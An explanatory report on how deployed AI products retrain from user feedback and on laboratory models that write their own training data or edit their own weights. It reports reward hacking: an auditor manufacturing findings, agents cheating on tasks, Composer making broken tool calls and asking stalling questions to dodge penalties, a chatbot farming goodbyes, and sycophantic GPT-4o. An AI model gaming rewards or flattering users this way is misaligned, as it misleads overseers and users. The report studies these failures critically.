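Improving the reward can help more than adding a penalty. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Their first reward was higher for more alarming findings, so the auditor learned to manufacture them. A second reward, for detecting a behaviour the researchers had planted, taught it to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and pick the stronger one worked better. The researchers also included models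 with nothing to find, which kept false alarms rare. The auditor's investigations then scored 72.7 for quality, against 68.0 for those of the much larger Opus 4.6.

Developers of released models have made progress too, though unevenly. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan reports that across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Several others, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more than 10% of the time. Even at a rate of 4.1%, an agent that meets 50 such opportunities in a day would cheat about twice. If the developer trains the next checkpoint on runs that passed, the training data will probably include some of these cheats.

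## Which deployed products retrain their models from use?

A company with a product in daily use can also treat its users' reactions as grades. When an employee accepts the travel agent's booking, or cancels it and starts again, the company learns something about that booking that no test set contains. It can train the next checkpoint on thousands of such reactions.

A deployed product can learn from its users even though each checkpoint's weights stay fixed. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the weights of a frontier model are frozen once a company deploys it, and praising the model in a chat does not change them. But the company can save that praise, train on it later and release a new checkpoint under the same name.

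| Kind of update | Time between updates | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | Weeks or months | The company collects conversations, trains a new version and tests it before release | ChatGPT, Meta's AI characters |
| Frequent retraining | Hours | A pipeline turns users' live reactions into rewards and replaces the checkpoint several times a day | Cursor's Tab and Composer |
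| Change during use | None | The model updates its own weights as part of its normal operation | Research systems |

The last row includes systems that train in idle time, such as one Google published in October 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that even this system follows training rules set by people.

### Retraining on collected conversations

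ChatGPT improves partly through further training on users' conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The training is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and users can opt out. It is off by default for business and education plans and for companies that build on OpenAI's models through its API (OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists the plans). So if the travel company had built its agent on the API, OpenAI would not use the Lisbon bookings to train its next model unless the company agreed.

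GitHub adopted a similar policy for Copilot, its coding assistant. Since 24 April 2026 it has trained on the prompts, outputs and code snippets of individual subscribers who don't opt out, as GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that training on data from Microsoft's own employees had already led users to accept more suggestions.

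Neither company explains in these notices how a conversation becomes training data, but Meta has published far more about its own process. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each cycle started with conversations from the current version. Meta filtered out private and unsafe material and picked a varied sample, and trained annotators compared possible replies. Meta then trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to grade replies for rejection sampling, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some of the sampled replies came from a larger model that Meta doesn't deploy for this product, so the method is partly distillation.

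Users' own reactions played only a small part in this. Meta tried predicting several reactions, including heart emojis and written complaints, but found the data noisy. It used two predictions, whether the user would continue the chat within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and it used them only to help choose training examples.

A new version had to pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Meta also ran seven-day A/B tests, typically with 10% of traffic on each version. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both the share of days on which people used the characters and how much they used them.

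The exception, version 12, had the highest win rate on user conversations, where the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. On conversations from internal testers, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%, and in the A/B test usage fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce replies that the reward model scored unreliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

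This check protects engagement as Meta measures it. It would not catch a character that people chat with more than is good for them, because that character would do well in the A/B test.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor, a code editor with AI features, has published two cases of much faster retraining. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects a lot of data on which suggestions programmers accept or reject.

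Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

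0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted, which earns 0.15 on average, but not one with a 10% chance, which earns −0.15. The reward in the product also accounts for the suggestion's length and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The policy gradient described earlier holds only for outputs of the current checkpoint, so after each update Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users before it can collect data for the next step. Each round takes one and a half to two hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe no tests between the update and the release. Releasing a checkpoint without tests may be an acceptable risk for a tool like Tab, because a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion.

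The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. If they had been accepting 30 out of every 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. The model evidently improved mainly at withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. That helps people concentrate, but it isn't evidence that the model got much better at writing code.

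### Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for it:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
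4. The new checkpoint runs through Cursor's test suites, including one called CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint.

This takes about five hours. Cursor already trained Composer in simulated coding environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving Composer instructions, and live sessions include both.

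In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The quality gains are modest. If 100 in every 1,000 requests had led to a complaint, a 3.13% reduction would bring that to about 97. But a loop that runs several times a day could accumulate many small gains if they last.

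Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor had been discarding any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so these examples earned neither reward nor penalty. Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail the task anyway. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and the model fails a certain kind of task 70% of the time. A valid attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer's zero reward came from a data-cleaning rule that probably looked harmless, whereas Tab's zero reward for doing nothing is deliberate and useful.

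The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Programmers often want an agent to ask before it changes anything, so each question could have seemed sensible. The problem showed up in the overall rate of editing. Cursor noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward, without which the rate would have fallen sharply.

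Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to detect. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users with work to finish will complain. The argument is reasonable for code, which often visibly fails when it is wrong, but it works less well when users like the result of the hack.

### Later cases

Cursor's data has since helped train larger models. SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the model was trained on trillions of tokens recording how developers worked with Cursor's agents. This is periodic retraining, since the records were used to train a named release. SpaceX bought Cursor in August and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November (Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026)).

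Other companies can now buy such a loop from Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees. Its service lets customers connect an open-weight model to their own product, collect data on how well the model does, and retrain it automatically. According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory's customers include the legal software company Harvey and Rogo, which uses the service to train models to value businesses. The founders compare their approach to recursive self-improvement but say that keeping people in control of the training makes it much safer. The article gives no measured gains, so it is better evidence that companies want this service than that it improves their models.

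### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of training on users' reactions is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, agreeing with their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gave more detail. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting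 sycophancy.

A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up score makes up 10% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.72. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.71, and training then favours flattery. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

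Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and released the update because users had responded well.

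The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it partly measured how often users pressed thumbs-up, which training had just rewarded. A check before release can catch only problems that affect what it measures, and it adds little protection if it measures the same thing as the reward.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model version, which took about 24 hours.

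OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates.

OpenAI did not give up on user feedback, and says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe calls any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

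### Hearts and goodbyes

A Meta experiment puts numbers on the trade-off. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would get a heart emoji from the user. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on this prediction, and tested each on at least a million live prompts:

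| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. At the highest weight, it sometimes wrote "bye" in reply after reply. About one in 1,000 replies gets a heart, so a 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, compared with about 2,100 extra goodbyes.

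Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the actual change in hearts. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using it to block bad releases, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, since on its own it would have favoured the version with the most goodbyes.

### Who decides

In all four of the best-documented products, engineers chose the signals and training code computed the new weights. The biggest differences are in grading and approval:

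| Product | Who proposes the change | Who grades it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI characters | Training code, from conversations and annotators' comparisons | Reward models, annotators, automated tests and users in an A/B test | Meta, after automated tests and red-teaming |
| Cursor Tab | Training code, from accepted and rejected suggestions | Users | Cursor, with no described check on each checkpoint |
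| Composer | Training code, from users' responses | Users, then Cursor's test suites | Cursor, if the tests show no significant regression |
| GPT-4o update | Engineers, who combined several separate changes | Automated tests, expert testers and users in an A/B test | OpenAI's staff, despite some testers' doubts |

Cursor's posts don't mention a person signing off each checkpoint, and careful review would be difficult at this pace. Composer could go through 33 rounds of training during a seven-day A/B test like Meta's. OpenAI needed two days of full public use to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. In that time, Composer could have gone through nine more checkpoints, each trained on reactions to the one before. The short cycle also lets Cursor release a fix within hours, but only once its monitoring has found the problem.

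## Can a model change its own weights in the laboratory?

In the products above, engineers choose the training data and write the code that computes the new weights. In some laboratory systems, the model does part of that work, such as writing its own training text or choosing the training settings. In an experiment from November 2026, a model wrote new values directly into its weights, without training.

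### A model that writes its own training text

Suppose the travel company wants the agent to know a new policy without rereading it for every request. Fine-tuning the model on the policy document alone helps surprisingly little. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system from MIT that has the model write its own text about the document, such as "a $200 room in Lisbon is over the cap", and then trains the model on both. The paper calls this text, together with any training settings the model chooses, a self-edit.

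The model learns to write useful self-edits by trial and error:

1. It reads a passage and writes five self-edits.
2. For each one, a short fine-tuning run produces a changed copy of the model. The run trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The training code keeps the self-edit whose copy scored highest, and fine-tunes the original model to write more like it.

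This is rejection sampling again, but the grader scores the model that a self-edit produces rather than the text of the self-edit. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO and found it unstable in this setting.

They tested SEAL with Qwen2.5-7B on encyclopedia passages. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly without the passage:

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
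|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own text, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and text by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's own text, after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The most often quoted result is the rise from 33.5% to 47.0%. Adding the model's own text accounts for 6.2 points of that gain, and learning to write better text accounts for the other 7.3. With 200 passages, learning to write better text added only 2.8 points.

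SEAL's other test used eight puzzles from ARC, in which the model has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In each self-edit, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, chose which altered examples to train on (such as rotated grids), the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and which tokens to learn from. It made five attempts per puzzle, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning and none without fine-tuning. The best settings that people had found by hand scored 100%. The researchers had picked puzzles that a well-configured fine-tuning run could solve, so the 72.5% can't be compared with ordinary ARC scores.

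Testing a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires fine-tuning a whole model and then asking it questions. One round tested five self-edits for each of 50 passages, three times each. These 750 runs took about six hours on two H100 processors. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every training passage, which a document such as a travel policy doesn't include. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions too, but it would then be learning partly from its own judgement, with the problems described earlier.

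### Letting the model choose the method

In SEAL, people wrote the prompt, or template, that the model uses to list the passage's implications. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write the template and choose the training settings. In one version, they also gave the model an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far. The archive started with templates from SEAL.

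These are the percentages of correct answers on 200 passages that were not used for training:

| Rounds of training | Human template: implications | Human template: rewrite the passage | Model's template, no archive | Model's template, with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 50.3 | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 26.3 | 46.9 | 27.9 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 45.6 | 27.9 | 45.1 |
| 3 | 27.9 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 37.7 |
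| 4 | 27.4 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 36.5 |

The model's best template reached 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human one. With margins of error of about three points, that gap is probably real. The initial 4.4% came from a learning rate so high that it badly damaged the edited copy. Two similar failures during training went into the archive as bad examples, and the next templates avoided the mistake.

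Without the archive, the model's templates drifted towards metaphors and paradoxes. One suggests lines like "X is like a gear in a machine", which would probably not help anyone remember a date. With the archive, the model settled on paraphrasing the passage in several formats and then listing implications, which roughly combines the two human templates it started with. Those two stayed at the top of the archive throughout, so the model's near-success owes a lot to human ideas.

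The templates also became almost identical. With the archive, the average similarity among the five templates in a round rose from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means the same text. The archive made the loss of variety worse because it kept showing the model the same examples.

Surprisingly, the best human template got worse with training, although SEAL's had improved. Cheong and colleagues suspect that the model learned to write shorter, safer rewrites that left out facts. They also removed the original passage from the training text and reused settings tuned for an older model, so their scores aren't directly comparable with SEAL's.

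### What a new fact does to the old ones

These experiments mostly apply one self-edit to a fresh copy of the model. A deployed agent would have to keep its edits, and each new edit could damage what the agent had learned before.

A toy model with two weights shows why. Suppose it computes the hotel cap for Porto as w₁ and for Lisbon as w₁ + w₂, with w₁ = 150 and w₂ = 30. It correctly gives $150 for Porto and $180 for Lisbon. The company then raises the Porto cap to $160, and training on that fact alone moves w₁ to 160. The model now gives $190 for Lisbon, although nobody changed the Lisbon cap. A language model has billions of weights, but its facts and skills share them in much the same way. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny models more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer.

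Zweiger and colleagues measured how much SEAL forgets by updating it on eight passages in sequence and retesting it on the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but never collapsed completely. An agent that updated itself once a day would reach eight updates in just over a week.

SEAL's reward didn't penalise forgetting. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) adds such a penalty, and the model learns which of its layers to update for each new text.

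Researchers at Google have tried storing new knowledge in separate weights. In the toy model, this would mean adding a third weight, w₃ = 10, that affects only Porto. Their work builds on *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) and on a design in which blocks of weights update at different rates. For example, a fast block might update every 1,000 tokens and the slowest every 100,000. The fast blocks hold recent information and the slow ones hold lasting knowledge.

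Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, add a "sleep" phase in which the model stops taking input and goes through two stages:

1. **Consolidation.** The model activates unused weights in a slower block. Its smaller version, without these weights, then acts as a teacher for the larger one, which learns to reproduce what the smaller one knows. This frees the faster weights for new information.
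2. **Dreaming.** The model writes its own practice text and trains on it. To mix subjects, it routes the text at random through parts of the network that normally handle different kinds of input.

Google described the work in a blog post on 27 October 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that the model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another with almost no loss on the earlier ones, while ordinary fine-tuning caused forgetting. The model also beat an earlier self-editing method at learning facts from documents. This is the most promising result on forgetting so far, but the supply of unused weights is presumably limited, and learning a few languages involves far fewer updates than years of daily use would.

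The vocabulary is confusing because "dreaming" and "sleep" refer to different methods. Anthropic's "dreaming", described earlier, rewrites stored notes without changing the weights. In another paper called *Language Models Need Sleep*, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, the model moves recent context into a set of fast-changing weights, mainly to reduce the computation needed for long tasks.

### Rules now, training later

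MetaClaw (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also trains while nobody is using it. It is built for a personal agent that edits files and runs commands, and it improves the agent at two speeds.

When the agent fails, a language model reads the trace and writes a rule, such as "verify a file path before reading". The harness can add that rule to the prompt for the next task. The system also collects later runs, and a reward model scores them. Once it has enough scored runs, the system uses GRPO to train an adapter on a cloud service. Loading the new weights briefly interrupts the agent, so a scheduler waits until the user is likely to be away: during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in the user's calendar. If the user comes back early, training pauses and resumes later.

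The two speeds can interfere with each other. Suppose the agent gets a Lisbon price wrong in the morning and gains a rule about city tax at noon. Training on the morning's failure would penalise the model for a mistake that the rule has already fixed. MetaClaw therefore labels each run with the version of the rules it used, and discards the older runs whenever the rules change.

Xia and colleagues tested the system on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. With both rules and training, Kimi-K2.5's accuracy rose from 21.4% to 40.6%, close to the 41.1% that GPT-5.2 scored without MetaClaw. Rules alone raised accuracy by at most 32% of its starting value, which would take Kimi-K2.5 to about 28%. Most of its gain therefore seems to depend on the training.

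The team designed the benchmark themselves, and it suits this kind of learning. The same conventions, such as timestamp formats, keep coming up, and in the longer simulation the agent gets feedback after each question. A real user's work is less regular and rarely comes with such immediate feedback. The published procedure also loads the new weights as soon as training ends, without testing them first.

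### A model that edits its weights by reasoning

All of these systems use ordinary training to compute the new weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and asked it to get better at competition mathematics by changing them itself. Their software blocked gradients and every kind of training.

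A session starts with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. At each turn, the model can run Python code that reads or changes the weights, have the original and edited versions answer practice problems, or read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. It gets 200 code runs and 20 runs of the network. The edits apply to the version being tested, so a bad edit can't impair the model that is doing the reasoning.

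In one early session, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, about 80% of the model's answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of those it finished were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it had trouble stopping. It averaged the hidden states at layer 8 for 20 finished answers and for 20 unfinished ones, and took the direction from one average to the other, u, scaled to length one. It then changed two of the layer's weight matrices:

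W′ = W − 0.05 uuᵀW

If the old matrix produced an output y, the new one produces y − 0.05(u · y)u. An output with a component of 10 along u now has a component of 9.5, and its components at right angles to u stay the same. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a barely statistically significant gain.

The model chose the layer, the direction and the strength, but the researchers had instructed it to start with its wrong and unfinished answers, look for the components responsible and try several strengths. They also supplied a function that applies exactly this formula.

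### The paired test and the reserved problems

A score can change by a point or two through luck alone, so Fan and colleagues compared the two versions of the model problem by problem. Both answered the same 490 held-out problems eight times each, with matching random seeds. For each problem, the test computes

d = (correct answers with the edit − correct answers without it) / 8

A problem that goes from four correct answers to six has d = 0.25. The average of all 490 values is the change in accuracy. If the edit did nothing, each d would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the researchers randomly flipped the signs of the values 100,000 times and counted how often the average was at least as high as the real one. They chose the problems and the test before running it.

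For a further set of eight sessions, they added a check before submission. The software kept 300 practice problems out of the model's reach. When the model had settled on an edit, the software tested it once on 256 of these and reported the result, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit. All eight sessions used the limit of 4,096 tokens, while the final test allowed 16,384:

| Session | Edit the model settled on | Change on reserved problems (points) | Decision | Held-out accuracy (57.2% without an edit) |
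|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a "time-step" setting by 3.0 in seven layers | +2.5 | Submitted | 57.8% |
| 2 | Reversed what layer 63 writes along one direction and made it four times as large | +6.6 | Submitted | 61.3% |
| 3 | None | – | Withdrew | – |
| 4 | None | – | Withdrew | – |
| 5 | Raised a decay setting in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 6 | Lowered a decay setting in nine layers | +0.2 | Withdrew | – |
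| 7 | None | – | Withdrew | – |
| 8 | Raised the time-step setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | 63.8% |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance. In session 8, 439 answers were correct only with the edit and 182 only without it. The difference of 257 correct answers out of 3,920 is a 6.6-point gain, which chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tries. The gain in session 1 could easily be due to chance.

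The five withdrawals are somewhat encouraging because the model didn't submit edits that its tests failed to support. But the check on reserved problems was better at catching useless edits than at ranking useful ones. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on that check, but one turned out to be worth about half a point and the other 6.6.

### Where the 6.6 points came from

The best edit, which was also the simplest, raised the time-step setting in 48 layers that each keep a running summary of the text so far. According to the model's explanation, a higher setting makes older information fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. An engineer who suspected this setting could have found the same edit by trying a few values.

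Much of the gain seems to come from finishing more answers. The share that ran out of tokens fell 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, slightly more than accuracy rose. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers were stuck in a loop, so most of the unfinished ones were probably just long, and a higher limit might have let the model finish some of them without any edit. Finishing within the limit helps anyone who pays by the token, but it isn't evidence that the model got better at mathematics. The 490 problems came from the same collection as the practice problems, so the results don't show whether faster fading harms other work, such as answering questions about a long contract.

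Fan and colleagues plot the accuracy of the "model in use", which rises from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and finally 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the rise does not show a model building on its own improvements. It depends on the order of the sessions. If session 8 had come first and session 1 second, accuracy would have jumped to 63.8% and then dropped to 57.8%. Only one of the six possible orders of the three edits gives a steady rise. Fan and colleagues list as future work having the edited model run the next session on itself, which would test for recursive self-improvement.

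### Smaller models

All three smaller models in the same family failed. The 2B model made no edit. Nine in ten of its code runs produced errors, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".

The 4B model mostly guessed. In each of its 17 paired tests, the edited version solved none of the problems, while the original solved 40% to 50%. The model still kept adding changes, and withdrew them all at the end.

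The 9B model added random noise to its weights and tested the result only on problems it already got wrong, so the test could not detect a drop in accuracy. It submitted the edit, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on one complete session per smaller model. The comparison is also uneven, because the 27B model's successful sessions used a shorter token limit, which allowed more tests, and the smaller models were never run with that limit. With the longer limit, the 27B model withdrew its edit too. The smaller models' sessions also lacked a check on held-out problems, which would almost certainly have exposed the 9B model's edit.

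### Repairing a damaged copy

A failed session could mean that the model is bad at editing, or that no edit would have helped. To distinguish these explanations, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model, so that they knew a repair existed. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with very strong noise, and the copy then solved none of 200 held-out problems. They asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupted.

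After several failed attempts, the model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median. In the damaged matrix, the largest was 1,397 times the median, compared with at most about 162 times in any other. The model capped the extreme values in that matrix, but it also wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread and applied the same cap to 19 other matrices. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised accuracy to 55.0%.

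The repair also worked on tasks the model had never tested. On six sets of image problems, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. The smaller models did not raise the accuracy of their own damaged copies above zero.

This fault was unusually easy to spot because the researchers chose noise strong enough to break the copy, which left weights that a simple scan could find. They had first tried weaker noise, but it barely affected the copy's accuracy. Most faults people want to fix in a language model, such as a habit of inventing facts, probably aren't confined to eight rows of one matrix.

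## Why is no model left to change its own weights unsupervised in production?

As of early December 2026, no company is known to run a general-purpose language model that decides what to learn from its users and deploys the updated weights without human approval. Cursor comes closest with its Composer agent, which gets new weights about every five hours, but engineers wrote the reward, and each checkpoint has to pass tests before release.

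This claim would be wrong if it covered every kind of learning system or use outside production. Educative, a site for programming courses, describes Google's ad ranking as a system that learns online and adapts within minutes to what people are searching for. That system has one narrow job, and clicks soon show whether its predictions were right. A hobbyist can also run a self-training agent at home. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes software that trains a personal agent from its conversations, and MetaClaw, described in the previous section, loads new weights without testing them. Both are research projects. The OpenClaw-RL experiments used a 4-billion-parameter agent, and another model played the users, including a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written.

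Companies that sell continual learning use human judgment or tests to control what their models learn. Datawizz (2026) announced a service that learns from signals such as reopened support tickets, but it checks each update against current traffic before releasing it in stages. Trajectory has lawyers, doctors and other experts define what counts as a good result, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. Engram has the most ambitious plan. Its founders told Sequoia Capital, their investor, in *Memory and Continual Learning* that they imagine everyone having a model that is always training. In August 2026, AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* still listed Engram's work for Microsoft 365 as a pilot.

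### Later facts push out earlier ones

Forgetting is the main technical obstacle. SEAL gradually lost earlier passages over eight updates, and a longer experiment shows how much depends on the training text. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, each update building on the last. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one version, the training text repeated each fact in two fixed formats. In another, it gave 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences.

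After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. The original model scored 91% with the fact in its prompt, although that figure comes from more lenient grading.

O'Neill and colleagues then taught the model one fact followed by ten others, and varied the training text for each part separately. These are the percentages of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly:

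| Training text for the first fact | Ten later facts, repeated statements | Ten later facts, varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Whether the model retained a fact depended on how the researchers taught later, unrelated facts, not on how well they had taught the original one. An agent that updates itself every night would therefore have to make every later update correctly to keep what it learned on the first night.

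The usual remedy is rehearsal, which mixes some of the old training material with the new. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that after five later updates, rehearsal raised a model's retention of its first task from 19.3% to 84.8%. But over one full cycle of six tasks, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by 13.7 points. The model had lost some of the ability it had before the researchers taught it these tasks, so a developer has to test those older abilities as well.

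### What it takes to notice a one-point fall

Suppose the travel agent handles 90% of requests correctly, and an update lowers this to 89%. To detect the fall, the company runs both versions on test requests and compares the scores. The usual standard accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of noticing a real one, which correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula. The number of test answers needed from each version is

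n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 0.01² ≈ 14,700

Giving both versions the same requests can reduce this number, because only requests where their outcomes differ matter. If the update changes the outcome on 4% of requests, about 3,100 requests are enough. But the best edit by Fan and colleagues changed the outcome on 621 of 3,920 answers, about 16%. At that rate, the company would still need about 12,400 requests.

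That covers one ability. A general-purpose model has hundreds, but suppose the developer tests only 50, with 15,000 answers each. Testing each update then takes 750,000 answers, which cost $7,500 at one cent each. At Composer's pace of nearly five updates a day, testing would cost about $36,000 a day. A company with a popular product could afford that for a single shared model, though the expense would be inconvenient.

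If an update changes nothing, each of the 50 tests has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall, so the developer should expect about 1.25 false alarms per update. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but require even more answers. Slow declines are even harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89.9% takes about 1.4 million answers per version, yet ten such falls add up to a full percentage point. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, solves most of this problem.

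Larger samples also can't reveal a problem that no test measures, such as the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update.

### Undoing a bad update

A developer can read a false memory note, see what is wrong and delete it. But a weight change is a long list of small numbers, and even a specialist would struggle to say what they do, as Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* explains.

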